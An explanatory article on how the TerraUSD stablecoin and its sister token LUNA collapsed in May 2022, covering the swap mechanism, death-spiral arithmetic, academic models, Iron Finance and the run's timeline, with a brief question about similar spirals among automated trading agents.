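# The Terra-Luna collapse and the risk of similar spirals among automated agents

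## What were UST and LUNA, and what was meant to keep UST at one dollar?

TerraUSD, or UST, was a digital token designed to trade at one US dollar. The price of its sister token, LUNA, floated freely. Both ran on Terra, a blockchain (a public ledger of transactions that many computers keep jointly) built by Terraform Labs, a company that Do Kwon and Daniel Shin founded in 2018. Shortly before May 2022, Terra's tokens had a combined value of about $50 billion, according to *Anatomy of a Run*, a history of the system that Liu, Makarov and Schoar reconstructed from 228 million of its transactions. In May, almost all of that value disappeared within days. The rule that was supposed to restore UST's price made the fall worse.

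### Stablecoins, with and without reserves

Most cryptocurrencies swing too much in price to serve as money. A stablecoin is a crypto token meant to keep a fixed price, called its peg, which is usually one dollar. People use stablecoins to hold money between trades and to send payments. *Stablecoins* (Mahrous, Caprolu and Di Pietro, 2025), a survey of 209 academic documents, distinguishes coins that hold their price with collateral, those that do so by algorithmically controlling their supply, and those that combine both methods.

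The usual measure of a token's size is its market capitalisation, which is the latest price of one unit times the number of units in existence. Dollar stablecoins had a total market capitalisation of $282.2 billion on 26 November 2026, according to CoinLab's *Stablecoin supply is down $20.8B in 2026, first annual drop since 2023* (2026). The figure is easy to interpret for a coin that trades at a dollar, but needs more care for a token with a floating price. In January 2019 Terraform sold LUNA at $0.80, out of an initial supply of one billion, which implies a market capitalisation of $800 million. The sale brought in $62 million. Buyers had paid $0.80 for a small part of the tokens, and the formula applies that price to all of them, although nobody could have sold a billion LUNA at that price.

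The largest stablecoins have reserves. A company takes in a dollar, issues a coin and holds the dollar in reserve. A 2026 discussion paper from the ESM, the euro area's rescue fund, lists these reserves as cash, bank deposits and short-term government securities. Holders can return the coin for a dollar. If the coin slips to $0.98 on an exchange, a trader can buy it there, return it to the issuer for $1 and keep two cents. Such trades, called arbitrage, normally pull the two prices together because the buying pushes up the lower one. This works as long as traders believe the issuer has the dollar. In March 2023, when several American banks failed, even USDC, one of the two biggest reserve-backed coins, lost its peg for a time.

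An algorithmic stablecoin has no such pile of dollars. In the definition that *What Drives the (In)stability of a Stablecoin?* (2023) uses, it expands and contracts its supply by rule, without collateral from outside the system, and it buys back its coins with a second token that the system itself creates. UST was the best-known coin of this type, and LUNA was the second token. (In 2022 a foundation linked to Terraform also built up a reserve of bitcoin, but the rule described below did not draw on it.)

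### The native swap

Terra's central mechanism was a smart contract called the native swap. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that runs as written whenever someone sends it tokens. The native swap exchanged one UST for one dollar's worth of newly created LUNA, and one dollar's worth of LUNA for one newly created UST. It destroyed the tokens it received in either exchange.

The contract needed LUNA's market price to calculate how much LUNA was worth one dollar. A blockchain cannot observe outside prices, so the contract relied on an oracle, a service that reports them to it. Terra's oracle took the LUNA price from ordinary crypto exchanges and updated it every 30 seconds. The contract did not need a market price for UST because it counted each UST as one dollar, whatever its price elsewhere. Traders profited from the difference between that fixed value and UST's market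 price.

Suppose LUNA trades at $80 (it peaked at about $119 in April 2022) and UST slips to $0.98. A trader buys 1,000 UST on an exchange for $980 and sends them to the swap contract, which destroys them and creates $1,000 worth of LUNA, or 12.5 LUNA. The trader sells the LUNA on an exchange for $1,000, making $20 less the swap fee. Buying the 1,000 UST adds to demand and destroying them reduces supply, so both push the price up towards a dollar. Other traders do the same until the gap is too small to be worth trading on.

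When UST is at $1.02, the trade runs the other way. The trader buys 12.5 LUNA for $1,000 and sends them to the swap, which destroys them and creates 1,000 UST. The trader sells these for $1,020. The trade increases the supply of UST and slightly reduces the supply of LUNA, and the extra selling pushes the price of UST down.

In the first of these trades, with UST at $0.98, the trader's $1,000 came from whoever bought the 12.5 new LUNA. The issuer of a reserve-backed coin would have paid the trader from its bank account, but Terra's mechanism had no such account. Terra Classic Docs' *About the Terra Protocol*, the project's own manual, describes LUNA as the token that absorbs the stablecoins' price swings. It notes that when the supply of UST shrinks, the supply of LUNA grows and LUNA's price drops.

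The peg held for long stretches. In February and March 2021, the launch of Mirror, a Terra service for tokens that track share prices, created a surge of demand that lifted UST well above a dollar, and holders turned LUNA into UST much as the design intended. In the months before the crash, UST mostly traded within a quarter to half a percent above its peg. Liu and colleagues point out that the fee for turning LUNA into UST was then around 1%, so traders couldn't profit from gaps that small. Those calm months are therefore weaker evidence for the arbitrage than they seem. The supply of UST still grew to 18.5 billion, and Terraform itself created most of the new coins. Twenty-six addresses account for 90% of all the LUNA used to make UST, and Terraform controlled all of them except those of the trading firm Jump Trading and a Terra exchange.

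Terraform claimed in its manual that the protocol would keep its stablecoins steady "regardless of market size, volatility, or demand". Reyes (2026), in *Kupetz, Jonathan and others v Terraform Labs Pte Ltd and others*, a Singapore judgment on investors' losses, records that Terraform and Kwon conceded before trial that this claim was false and fraudulent, as was the claim that a holder could always exchange one UST for a dollar's worth of LUNA.

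### Where LUNA's value came from

Every dollar the swap paid out had to come from someone willing to buy LUNA. Liu and colleagues give three reasons why people would want it.

One reason to hold LUNA was the income from staking it, which means pledging it to one of the validators (the operators who check transactions and add them to the ledger). In return, holders received a share of the network's fees and other rewards, along with votes on how to run the network. Fortune (2021) likened this to a stock dividend: when someone buys an ice cream with UST, the payment carries a small fee, as a credit card payment does, and the fee goes to LUNA's owners. Terraform had used this argument from early on. Terra (2018), a draft white paper, describes the fees as giving LUNA "tangible, non-speculative value", but the draft was for a different system, with a fixed supply of LUNA and a reserve of deposited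 LUNA that was always to be worth more than the stablecoins in circulation.

People also needed LUNA for some of the applications on Terra, and speculators bought it in the hope that its price would rise.

How much each of these contributed is hard to determine, but fees made up less of the income than the comparison with a dividend suggests. Through most of 2021, fees and similar rewards supplied less than half of what stakers earned. The rest came from airdrops, free tokens that Terra projects handed out as marketing. Some of the everyday spending may also have taken place outside the network. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Chai, the Korean payment app that was Terra's showcase, did not process its payments on the blockchain and that Terraform had faked the transactions.

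Between the end of September 2021 and 6 May 2022, exchanges, Terraform and the network's administrative accounts made up 84% of the volume of LUNA moved. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the demand was speculative. The inference is reasonable but loose, because volume counts a token every time it moves, so someone who trades daily adds far more to it than someone who stakes for a year. Part of the 84% is also Terraform moving its own tokens.

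*Rational Ponzi Games in Algorithmic Stablecoin* (2022) accepts that LUNA should still have had at least some value, because people used the Terra blockchain every day. The paper says any two-token design requires the second token to have some value, but this condition doesn't specify how much is enough to back billions of dollars of UST.

### Why people held UST

A stablecoin is useful on a blockchain in the way cash is useful in a market. People paid with UST, traded it against other tokens and put it into Terra's applications. Most of it, though, sat in one place. Anchor, a lending service on Terra, took deposits of UST and paid about 19.5% a year on them. On Aave and Compound, the main lending services of the larger Ethereum blockchain, the major stablecoins were earning 2 to 3% in early 2022. So $10,000 brought in $1,950 a year at Anchor and perhaps $250 elsewhere, for holding what looked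 like the same thing, a digital dollar. (Terraform was subsidising the difference.)

Right before the crash, Anchor held around 12 billion of the 18.5 billion UST in existence. Another 3 billion was in a community account, leaving about 3.5 billion for all other uses. Most addresses that used Anchor did so on their first day on Terra, so the interest rate seems to have drawn their owners there.

A depositor of this sort cares more about the peg than about anything else on the network. If UST fell to 84 cents, the depositor would lose a full year of interest at 19.5%. Unlike a shopkeeper who takes UST because customers have it, the depositor has no reason to stay except the interest.

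### Two kinds of feedback

In normal times the swap worked by self-correcting feedback, in which a movement sets off a response that pushes the other way, as when a thermostat turns on the heating in a cold room. When UST fell below a dollar, traders bought it, which raised its price until the gap closed and they no longer had a reason to buy.

In self-reinforcing feedback, a change triggers a response that pushes further in the same direction. *Anchoring trust in money* (2026), a chapter in the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, describes how money itself depends on this kind of loop. Sellers accept a currency because they know other sellers will, and wider use brings wider acceptance, which leads to still wider use. If people begin to doubt that every unit is good for its face value, the process can reverse quickly.

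Terra had a loop like this too, and while it ran upwards Terraform advertised it, with the line "The more Terra is used, the more Luna is worth" in the manual. Demand for UST led people to destroy LUNA to create UST. With less LUNA around, its price tended to rise, and a more valuable LUNA made UST look safer, which helped demand. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues observe that deposits at Anchor tended to pick up when LUNA was rising, though that alone cannot show which caused the other.

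The self-correcting loop and the self-reinforcing one both relied on the swap. Each time traders used it to lift UST back to a dollar, they brought new LUNA onto the market, which hardly mattered when the amounts were small.

An asset's fundamental value is what it is worth for reasons that do not depend on its current price. A price is reflexive when it changes the fundamental value it is supposed to measure. LUNA's price was supposed to measure the worth of the Terra network, but the network's main product was UST, and people had grounds to trust UST only while LUNA was worth a lot. A fall in LUNA's price therefore made the network itself worth less. The oracle also fed LUNA's price directly into the software. When LUNA was at $80, the swap created 0.0125 LUNA for each UST, and at $40 it would create twice as much. Anchor, which also lent out UST against LUNA as collateral, used the oracle's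 price to set its borrowing limits.

### Automated agents

An automated agent is any program that trades or sets prices without a person approving each action. The swap contract was one of many in the system. Other examples are a bot that buys UST at 98 cents and swaps it, and the Anchor contract that reset the interest rate for borrowers every three hours by a fixed formula.

An AI agent is an automated agent whose decisions come from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, or from another model that learned its behaviour from data. Nobody writes its trading rule in advance, so people have to discover how it responds to a falling price by testing or watching it.

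Both kinds of program read prices, and their trades move the prices that other programs read. Each program may be acting sensibly on its own terms, as was the trader who bought UST at 98 cents. Terra is only a partial precedent, because the depositors and trading firms that used its contracts could decide for themselves how to act. It is an open question whether many automated agents, reacting to each other's prices and trades, can produce the same kind of loop.

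## Why can a peg backed by its own sister token collapse?

The native swap could not run out of LUNA, but the peg depended on people buying the new tokens at close to the old price. Each UST redeemed creates one dollar's worth of new LUNA, so redeeming $1 million of UST creates 12,500 LUNA when LUNA trades at $80 and 1 million when it trades at $1. In the loop that traders call a death spiral, selling those tokens pushes the price down further, and the next redemption then creates even more of them.

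Liu and colleagues compare UST to perpetual convertible debt with a face value of $1. Convertible debt is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares in the borrowing company, and it is perpetual if the borrower never has to repay it. For UST, LUNA took the place of the shares. An ordinary convertible bond converts into a fixed number of shares, so converting becomes less attractive when the share price falls. But one UST could always be converted into a dollar's worth of LUNA, so each conversion created more new tokens when LUNA's price was lower. LUNA owners who expected a wave of conversions did better to sell before it came, and their sales also lowered the price.

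### The arithmetic of redemption

The coverage ratio is the market value of all LUNA (M) divided by the value of all outstanding UST (U). Suppose, using hypothetical figures rather than Terra's, that there are 400 million LUNA at $50 each, so M is $20 billion. If U is $10 billion, the coverage ratio is 2. Let k be the number of dollars M loses for each dollar of UST that holders redeem for LUNA, if they then sell that LUNA.

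A lower price reduces the value of every LUNA, including the ones nobody is selling, so k can be more than one. Suppose traders redeem $100 million of UST, sell the new LUNA, and the price falls by 2%. The number of LUNA has grown by 0.5%, but each is worth 2% less, so M drops by about $300 million and k is about 3. With more buyers, the same sale might lower the price by only 1.25%, and k would be about 1.5.

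After R dollars of redemptions, coverage is (M − kR)/(U − R). Each dollar of UST redeemed removes k dollars of LUNA value, so coverage falls if k is greater than M/U and rises if k is smaller.

With k at 1.5, redemptions make the remaining UST safer. After $5 billion in redemptions, M is $12.5 billion and U is $5 billion, so coverage rises to 2.5. Holders can redeem all $10 billion and LUNA will still be worth $5 billion, so nobody has to hurry.

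The table shows what happens when k is 3, holders redeem in batches of $1 billion, and the swap uses the price from just before each batch.

| UST redeemed so far | Value of all LUNA (M) | UST outstanding (U) | Coverage | LUNA supply | LUNA price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20bn | $10bn | 2.00 | 400m | $50.00 |
| $2bn | $14bn | $8bn | 1.75 | 445m | $31.48 |
| $4bn | $8bn | $6bn | 1.33 | 520m | $15.39 |
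| $5bn | $5bn | $5bn | 1.00 | 585m | $8.55 |
| $6bn | $2bn | $4bn | 0.50 | 702m | $2.85 |

After $6 billion of redemptions, the supply of LUNA is about 1.75 times what it was and the price is about 6% of the starting price. The first batch created 20 million LUNA. The seventh would create 351 million, half the existing supply again, and the market couldn't absorb it: the last $2 billion of LUNA value would be gone after another $0.67 billion of redemptions, leaving some $3.3 billion of UST with nothing behind it. (Smaller batches make this worse, because more of the redemptions take place at the lower prices. In the limit the supply more than doubles by the $6 billion mark.)

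Most of the fall in price comes from buyers deciding that the whole network is worth less, and dilution causes little of it. If M had stayed at $20 billion, the same six batches would have increased the supply by about a third and lowered the price by about a quarter. In a real market, k would not stay constant. It would probably rise as buyers withdrew, and holders who saw coverage falling would have more reason to redeem quickly.

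UST can fall below a dollar even though the swap keeps paying a dollar's worth of LUNA per UST throughout the collapse, because traders need time to sell the LUNA. If LUNA loses 7% between the swap and the sale, the trader gets only 93 cents, and no arbitrageur will pay more than that for a UST. *What Drives the (In)stability of a Stablecoin?* uses a game to model the gap between the value the system assigns to its payment and the value the user gets. In good economic conditions, the game has only one equilibrium (an outcome that nobody gains by departing from alone), and in it the peg holds. In poor conditions, the peg breaks in every equilibrium, even in cases where the backing looks sufficient on paper.

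UST's price gave little warning of this, since the coin trades at a dollar whether coverage is 4 or 2. For this reason, *ASRI* (2026), a risk index for crypto markets, treats swings around the peg as a lagging indicator for algorithmic stablecoins. It adds that LUNA's rising price had hidden the weakness.

### Could buyers have priced the dilution in advance?

There is a good argument that none of this has to happen. A rational buyer of LUNA knows that UST holders can convert, and so pays only for the network's value minus their claims. Suppose the network in the example is worth $30 billion. UST holders have a claim to $10 billion, which leaves $20 billion for 400 million LUNA, or $50 each. If every UST holder converts at that price, they receive 200 million new LUNA. The full $30 billion is then split among 600 million LUNA, which is still $50 each. M has risen by a dollar for every dollar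 redeemed, so k is −1. Liu and colleagues make this argument, citing research on convertible debt, and it is correct but incomplete.

It also means nothing special happens when M and U are both $5 billion. A company with $5 billion of debt and $5 billion of share value isn't bankrupt, because it has assets worth $10 billion. Terra's investors seem to have used a simpler model, in which LUNA's value was the money available to redeem UST, and withdrawals sped up in May 2022 at about the time the two values became equal.

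In *A Luna-tic Stablecoin Crash*, Uhlig (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of currencies. If enough traders are indifferent between LUNA and other cryptocurrencies, they will absorb extra LUNA, and predictable conversions will not move its price. Uhlig suggests that Terra's founders may have had something like this in mind.

The $30 billion has to hold its value while people convert, but much of that value depended on their using UST. Liu and colleagues describe how a large sale of UST could weaken the peg, making UST less useful for payments and leading to more sales. Extra LUNA would also spread the network's fees over more tokens, making LUNA less attractive to speculators. A buyer had to estimate all of these effects together to work out in advance what a conversion would cost, and even insiders found it hard to judge how much risk was building up.

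Many buyers probably didn't attempt the calculation. Someone who holds LUNA because its price has been rising has no estimate of its value to fall back on when the price starts to fall. A buyer who did attempt it still had to guess what everyone else would do. A price of $50 may be fair if the other holders stay, but it is far too high if they are about to leave, and each one who leaves gives the rest more reason to follow. Liu and colleagues note that Terra's mixture of small savers and large trading firms made this guess harder.

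### What formal models find

LUNA can crash even if every trader is rational, as it does in Uhlig's model. The model is meant to explain why the crash took days, when rational traders should have marked LUNA down to its final price as soon as they saw the run coming.

In the model, traders learn that holders are going to redeem UST at a certain rate. At any moment there is some chance that the run will stop and LUNA will return to a normal market value. If the price falls low enough first, redemption ends. Over a short interval Δ, LUNA's price must satisfy

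m + bΔ = λΔ·n + (1 − λΔ)·m′

Here m is the current value of all LUNA, b is the dollar amount of UST that holders redeem per hour, λ is the chance per hour that the run stops, n is the value to which LUNA returns if it does, and m′ is LUNA's value at the end of the interval if the run continues. The left side is the value of what traders hold after absorbing the new tokens, and the right side is what they expect those holdings to be worth. During the run, part of LUNA's price comes from traders' hope of a recovery, so the price falls as the hours pass without one.

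LUNA's price also falls before redemptions begin. In Uhlig's main numerical example, traders expect redemptions worth half of LUNA's normal market value, starting 50 hours later. By the time the first holder redeems, the price has already roughly halved. Pricing in the dilution therefore mostly brings the fall forward rather than preventing it. The chance of a total collapse in this example is only about 1 in 25,000, but it grows quickly as expected redemptions become larger relative to LUNA. This fits many observers' worry that UST had become too big for LUNA to support.

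This result depends heavily on the assumption, which Uhlig calls strong, that LUNA returns to the same total value n however much UST people have redeemed in the meantime. On the convertible-debt view, it should return to a higher value because the network now has less debt. The model does match the fact that LUNA lost about half its value in May 2022 before most of the redemptions took place. But Uhlig also shows that some choice of λ and n will always fit the data, and so uses the model to interpret the crash without claiming to have tested it.

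In Uhlig's model, each UST holder leaves once the probability of collapse reaches a certain threshold. That threshold depends on what the holder gains by staying if UST survives, such as interest, and what the holder loses if it doesn't. A holder who would gain 5 cents on the dollar by staying, and who expects to be left with 20 cents after a collapse, should leave once the probability of collapse reaches about 6%. Because thresholds differ, holders leave one after another.

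d'Avernas, Maurin and Vandeweyer (2022), in *Can Stablecoins be Stable?*, ask how large a shock such a peg can survive. In their model, people hold a stablecoin because it is useful as money, and it stops being useful when it loses its peg. Demand drifts up and down and occasionally drops suddenly. When it drops, the issuer buys back coins and pays for them by issuing more of its own token, much as Terra did. The issuer keeps to its rule perfectly and may dilute the token's owners down to nothing. It cannot, however, make them put in more money, so the token's value cannot go below zero.

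The peg holds after a small drop in demand because the issuer's future income is still worth more than the cost of the coins it has to buy back. If the drop is large enough, that income is worth less than the cost, and the issuer cannot raise the money even through complete dilution. In a version of the model where d'Avernas and colleagues assume that the owners must cover any loss, the peg always holds.

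In their model, the combined value of the two tokens, $30 billion in the example above, falls in proportion to demand. If demand suddenly halves, $15 billion remains, which is enough to back $10 billion of UST. If demand falls by 70%, only $9 billion remains and the peg breaks. The peg can survive a fall of up to two-thirds. With coverage of 1, the limit would be a half, and with coverage of 0.5, a third. The peg therefore gets easier to break as coverage declines, with no abrupt change at the point where M equals U.

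Without collateral, the issuer's token has value only if demand for the stablecoin keeps growing, because the issuer's income comes from selling new coins. If that growth unexpectedly stopped for good, the token would become worthless and the peg would fail. There is also always an equilibrium in which both tokens are worthless simply because nobody expects them to have value. Since holders want compensation for the risk of a collapse, d'Avernas and colleagues suggest that an issuer that has to pay a high interest rate is probably less stable, and they point to the roughly 20% offered at Terra.

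This model treats a run only as an external fall in demand, so it can show how large a run the peg withstands, but not why a run starts or how a falling LUNA price feeds it. The two-thirds figure is probably too high for Terra, since a fall in demand of one half could easily have frightened holders and reduced demand further.

### The swap's own brake

Terra discouraged large swaps with a fee that rose with volume, which was meant to stop traders from manipulating the oracle's price. Without the fee, a trader could sell LUNA on outside exchanges until the price fell from $50 to $45, then swap 9 million UST for 200,000 LUNA. The trader could then buy LUNA on the exchanges until the price returned to $50 and swap the 200,000 LUNA for 10 million UST. The fee had to be high enough that trading large amounts through the swap was never easier than trading them on the exchanges that supplied its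 prices.

At first the fee was 2% on up to $400,000 of swaps a day, and it increased when volume went over that limit. As trading on the exchanges grew, Terra's voters raised the daily limit to $20 million in February 2021. After UST slipped from its peg in May 2021, they raised the limit to $135 million and cut the basic fee to 0.5%. They raised the limit again in February 2022, to $293 million, as trading continued to grow.

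A rising fee slows the creation of LUNA in a run, but it also lets UST fall further by weakening the arbitrage that supports its price. If heavy volume pushes the fee up to 10%, a trader who buys UST at 92 cents and swaps it for LUNA loses money, so the price has to fall below 90 cents before the trade can make a profit.

The limit was also small compared with the amount of UST. At $293 million a day, redeeming all 18.5 billion UST at the basic fee would have taken 63 days. A depositor afraid of being last won't wait two months, and will sell UST on an exchange for whatever it fetches. Raising the limit made the peg tighter in ordinary weeks but allowed faster dilution in a run, and it's hard to see a setting that would have worked for both.

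### Iron Finance and outside collateral

A system of this kind had collapsed before Terra. IRON, a stablecoin on the Polygon blockchain with a sister token called TITAN, failed on 16 June 2021. Unlike UST, it had outside collateral. About 75 cents of each dollar was in USDC, the reserve-backed stablecoin, and the other 25 cents was in TITAN. In the Federal Reserve research note *Runs on Algorithmic Stablecoins*, Adams and Ibert (2022) used IRON's blockchain transactions to study the run.

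Outside collateral should weaken the spiral considerably. A holder who redeems one IRON receives 75 cents of USDC and 25 cents' worth of TITAN, so each redemption creates a quarter as much of the sister token as it would without the USDC. If UST had worked this way in the example with k at 3, each dollar redeemed would have taken 75 cents off LUNA's value instead of $3. Holders could have redeemed all $10 billion of UST, and LUNA would still have been worth $12.5 billion.

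IRON's trouble, though, began with TITAN. After TITAN's price rose more than 600% in a week, some large holders sold, and it fell from $60 to almost nothing within a few hours. A flaw in the contract made matters worse. People paid partly in TITAN to create IRON, and the contract priced TITAN at its average over the previous ten minutes. If that average is $50 and the current price is $30, the contract accepts 0.005 TITAN as 25 cents, although it costs only 15 cents. A trader can add 75 cents of USDC to create one IRON for 90 cents, then sell it for up to a dollar. Traders did this in volume, and the peg broke.

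Using the current price would not have been a simple fix because, as Adams and Ibert point out, people can manipulate it. Terra's oracle supplied much fresher prices, which is why the swap needed its rising fee.

IRON also had a rule that increased the share of USDC by 0.25 percentage points an hour when the coin was below a dollar. At that rate, going from 75% to 100% would have taken 100 hours, but the run was over in less than a day.

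IRON traded for a while below 75 cents, less than the value of the USDC behind it, and then settled at around 75 cents. The collateral did not save the peg, but it did determine where the fall ended, whereas the swap gave UST no such floor.

The same company ran an identical system on another blockchain, Binance Smart Chain, with a sister token called STEEL. STEEL fell much less abruptly, and the IRON on that blockchain kept its peg. Adams and Ibert take this as evidence against a general loss of trust in the company or its mechanism, and attribute the run to TITAN's bubble and the large sales that followed. This is only one comparison, but it is unusually clean and agrees with the models, in which the same rules can survive a modest shock and fail in a large one.

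One remedy is full collateral, meaning a safe dollar behind every coin. In the 2022 model of d'Avernas and colleagues, an issuer with full collateral can always keep the peg, since it never needs to sell its own token to buy coins back. The journal version, *Can Stablecoins Be Stable?* (2026), adds that an issuer free to change its mind may not keep its promise to buy back coins when demand drops, even if it has the collateral, so rules that nobody can alter make the peg more stable.

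The collateral also has to hold its value in a crisis. Klages-Mundt and Minca (2019), in *(In)Stability for the Blockchain*, modelled coins like Dai, which speculators create by locking up a larger amount of a cryptocurrency such as ether. When ether falls, the speculators have to reduce their debt by buying back some of the stablecoins they created. If many do so together, they push the stablecoin's price up, and each further dollar of debt costs more than a dollar to repay. Say people want to hold $100 million of the coin and there are 100 million coins. Once speculators have bought back 10 million, the same demand makes each remaining coin worth $1.11. This spiral runs in the opposite direction from Terra's, because the stablecoin becomes too expensive, but in both spirals each attempt to fix the problem makes the next one more costly.

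Something very similar happened on 12 March 2020, when cryptocurrencies fell by about half in a day. Dai rose well above a dollar, some of its collateral sold for almost nothing, and the system ended up with a shortfall. In *While Stability Lasts*, Klages-Mundt and Minca (2020) later proved that their model has a stable region and an unstable one with larger price swings, and that a large enough shock can move the system from one to the other. They conclude that only assets whose prices don't move with the rest of the system can remove the problem completely. Dai's managers had resorted to one such asset when they accepted USDC as collateral. LUNA was nearly the opposite of such an asset, because people lost faith in it for the same reasons they lost faith in UST.

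Even an issuer with liquid outside reserves can lose its peg for a long time if it has too little capital of its own. Li and Mayer (2025), in *Financial Intermediation with Fragile Seigniorage*, a revision of a 2022 model, study reserve-backed coins and explicitly exclude algorithmic ones like UST. Their issuer holds some capital beyond what it owes to holders. When its reserves lose a little value, it sells some of them to buy back coins, and the peg holds. When its capital falls below a certain threshold, it abandons the peg to save the capital it has left. The coin then becomes less useful, demand for it falls, and the issuer earns less just when it needs income to rebuild its capital. This state can last a long time. Li and Mayer find that requiring the issuer to hold more capital improves stability more than restricting it to safer reserves.

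In *A Theoretical Approach to Stablecoin Design via Price Windows*, Molinet and Filos-Ratsikas reach a related conclusion about any coin that its issuer creates and redeems at fixed prices. Such a coin needs either reserves that are already stable or some additional mechanism to be stable in both the short and the long run.

Issuers have largely moved in this direction. Ling, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined 95 stablecoins then in operation and found that all were at least nominally fully collateralised. They excluded failed projects and coins worth less than $10 million, so the count covers only designs that survived.

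## What happened to Terra in May 2022?

UST first slipped from its peg on the evening of Saturday 7 May 2022. By the end of the following Friday, it traded below 20 cents and LUNA was worth almost nothing. Terra's blockchain recorded every withdrawal and swap in between, and Liu and colleagues matched that record with trading data from 19 exchanges. They can usually tell when something happened and which address did it, and often whether a program or a person acted. The ledger lists addresses without names, so linking an address to a firm takes further investigation.

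### The build-up

Through the middle of 2021 there were between 2 and 2.5 billion UST. The supply jumped that November after Kwon's proposal to swap 88.7 million LUNA, which had piled up in a community account, for UST passed. The swap contract created about 4 billion UST within a few days, charging fees of around 30% because the volume was so far over the daily limit. This increase had little to do with demand. By the start of May 2022 the supply was 18.5 billion, with about 12 billion in Anchor.

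Anchor lent some of these deposits to borrowers who put up staked LUNA or ether as collateral, and charged them by a formula:

annual borrowing rate = 2% + 42% × (loans ÷ deposits)

If borrowers took a quarter of the deposits, they paid 12.5% interest, or about 3.1% of total deposits. To pay every depositor 19.5% from interest alone, Anchor would have had to lend about two-thirds of its deposits at nearly 30%. It also kept the staking rewards on borrowers' collateral, but from December 2021 it paid depositors far more than it took in total.

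Anchor also paid its borrowers, in its own token, ANC. Liu and colleagues calculate that borrowing from Anchor always cost less than deposits there earned, once these payments and the rewards that borrowers gave up on their collateral are counted. Anyone could therefore profit by borrowing UST and depositing it straight back. Such loans always made up at least a fifth of the total and often as much as 60%, so some of Anchor's apparent business was the same money being borrowed and redeposited.

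A reserve fund covered the shortfall. Terraform put in $71 million in July 2021. In February 2022 the Luna Foundation Guard (LFG), which Kwon had announced a month earlier to defend the peg, added 510 million UST. Both sums came from swapping LUNA for UST, so the interest on UST also depended on LUNA's price. By April the subsidy had reached $6 million a day, a rate that would use up $510 million in 85 days.

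ANC holders, who voted on Anchor's terms, had a reason to keep the rate high. A high rate brought in deposits, which increased their share of the fees, while much of the risk fell on owners of LUNA. In March, ANC holders agreed to let the rate fall when the reserve was shrinking, but by at most 1.5 percentage points a month, starting on 1 May.

LUNA had already been falling with the rest of the crypto market since its peak on 5 April. By 7 May, all the LUNA in circulation was worth only about $4 billion more than all the UST. During April, more depositors left Anchor and fewer arrived. Among those who remained, 109 addresses held about 5 billion UST between them, so a small number of depositors could do a lot of damage by leaving.

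### 7 May

Two large holders withdrew UST from Anchor early on. An address that analysts call Wallet A withdrew 45 million UST at about five in the morning and sent it to Binance, the busiest conventional exchange for UST. Around noon another address, Wallet B, withdrew 175 million and moved it to the Ethereum blockchain without selling. Other large depositors started leaving Anchor at about the same time, and Wallet A sent more UST to Binance in the late afternoon and evening.

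At 21:44 Terraform took 150 million UST out of a pool on Curve, an exchange that runs as a contract on Ethereum. Traders there put one stablecoin into a shared pool and take out another, and a formula sets the price from the amounts in the pool. Terraform had planned the withdrawal because it was about to open a new pool. The withdrawal made UST scarcer in the pool without reducing the amount of other stablecoins that traders could take out, and UST's price there rose slightly. Liu and colleagues point out that this didn't hurt anyone trying to sell UST.

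Four minutes later Wallet A withdrew 85 million UST from Anchor, then sold all of it on Curve in a single trade. That pushed UST 0.8% below a dollar. More large sales followed, among them 150 million from Wallet B, and the gap reached 2.5%. Terraform's peg-defence bots, programs that traded on Curve to bring the price back, narrowed it to 0.5% for the rest of the day. (Liu and colleagues put the two wallets' withdrawals at 375 million UST in one place and 400 million in another. Either way it was about 2% of all UST.)

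As far as anyone can tell, people decided to make these withdrawals and sales. Both wallets moved large, irregular amounts hours apart, whereas a bot tends to make a steady stream of small trades. A trading firm may still have used a program to time its trades, which the ledger wouldn't show. The contracts carried out the orders. Anchor's contract paid each depositor who asked to withdraw, and Curve's lowered the price of UST with each sale.

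The holders could also see each other's transactions. In an ordinary bank run, depositors hear rumours or see a queue, but here anyone could look up a 175 million UST withdrawal soon after it happened. Liu and colleagues believe this made the run faster. Wallet B fits their account well, since its owner had the UST ready for nearly ten hours and sold only once others were selling. The timing can't prove that the owner was watching other wallets, because the falling price alone would have been enough reason to sell.

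Prices on Binance suggest that UST had already stopped returning to a dollar by midday. *Arbitrage Effectiveness and Stablecoin Run* (Joshi, 2025) estimated for each hour how much of a gap between UST and a dollar carried over from one observation to the next. Up to 6 May the figure was about 0.6, so a gap of 10 would shrink to 6, then to 3.6. Around noon on 7 May it rose to 1, meaning that gaps no longer shrank. About 1 billion UST left Anchor that day. The average value of buy orders waiting on Binance fell from $6.4 million in the first days of May to $3.7 million, while sell orders rose from $6.6 million to $10.7 million.

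Joshi attributes the failure to rising transaction costs on Terra and the fall in LUNA, which blocked the arbitrage. This may overstate the native swap's role in the earlier stability. Price gaps had mostly been too small to cover the swap fee, so ordinary buyers (or Terraform's bots) had probably been closing them. The thinning of buy orders is the more informative result, and it holds regardless of who those buyers were.

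### The defence

Over the next few days, Terraform and LFG spent about $2.5 billion trying to hold up UST's price. On 6 May, LFG had owned roughly 80,300 bitcoin and some $50 million in other stablecoins, and it used nearly all of these reserves. According to *Complaint* (Snyder, 2026), a lawsuit by the administrator winding up Terraform's estate, the company bought more than 250 million UST on 7 May and over 1.9 billion between 8 and 10 May.

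These purchases may explain why Binance traders placed orders on 7 May to buy 200 million more UST at the going price than they placed to sell, even as the price fell. Liu and colleagues suspect that the buyers were either bargain hunters or someone defending the peg, and Snyder's figure fits the second explanation. If Terraform was the buyer, other holders were offering UST as fast as it could buy.

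UST stayed close to a dollar until the evening of 9 May. Many small depositors saw the slight discount as a bargain and bought more, while large ones kept leaving. It was public knowledge that LFG was buying UST and roughly how much money it had. Each dollar it spent let someone sell but left less for everyone else, and its $2.5 billion could buy only about a fifth of the UST in Anchor. Depositors who worked this out had good reason to sell while LFG was still buying.

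Late on 9 May withdrawals accelerated and UST dropped to $0.75. That same evening LUNA's total value fell to that of UST, and social media discussions show that many holders thought LUNA could no longer back all the UST. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may have been a signal to leave. The effect of such a signal is hard to separate from that of the spiral itself, because by then the falls in UST and LUNA were each driving the other.

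### How the run reached LUNA

Most depositors never used the swap. Liu and colleagues estimate that at most 700 million of the 12 billion UST in Anchor went through it. The fee and the risk that LUNA would fall before they could sell it deterred people, so they sold their UST on exchanges at a discount. Arbitrageurs bought this UST and swapped it for LUNA. Between 7 and 13 May, users swapped 7.42 billion UST worth $4.65 billion at market prices, or about 63 cents each.

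Programs did much of this. The table groups the largest swappers that Liu and colleagues identified, who account for about two-fifths of the total.

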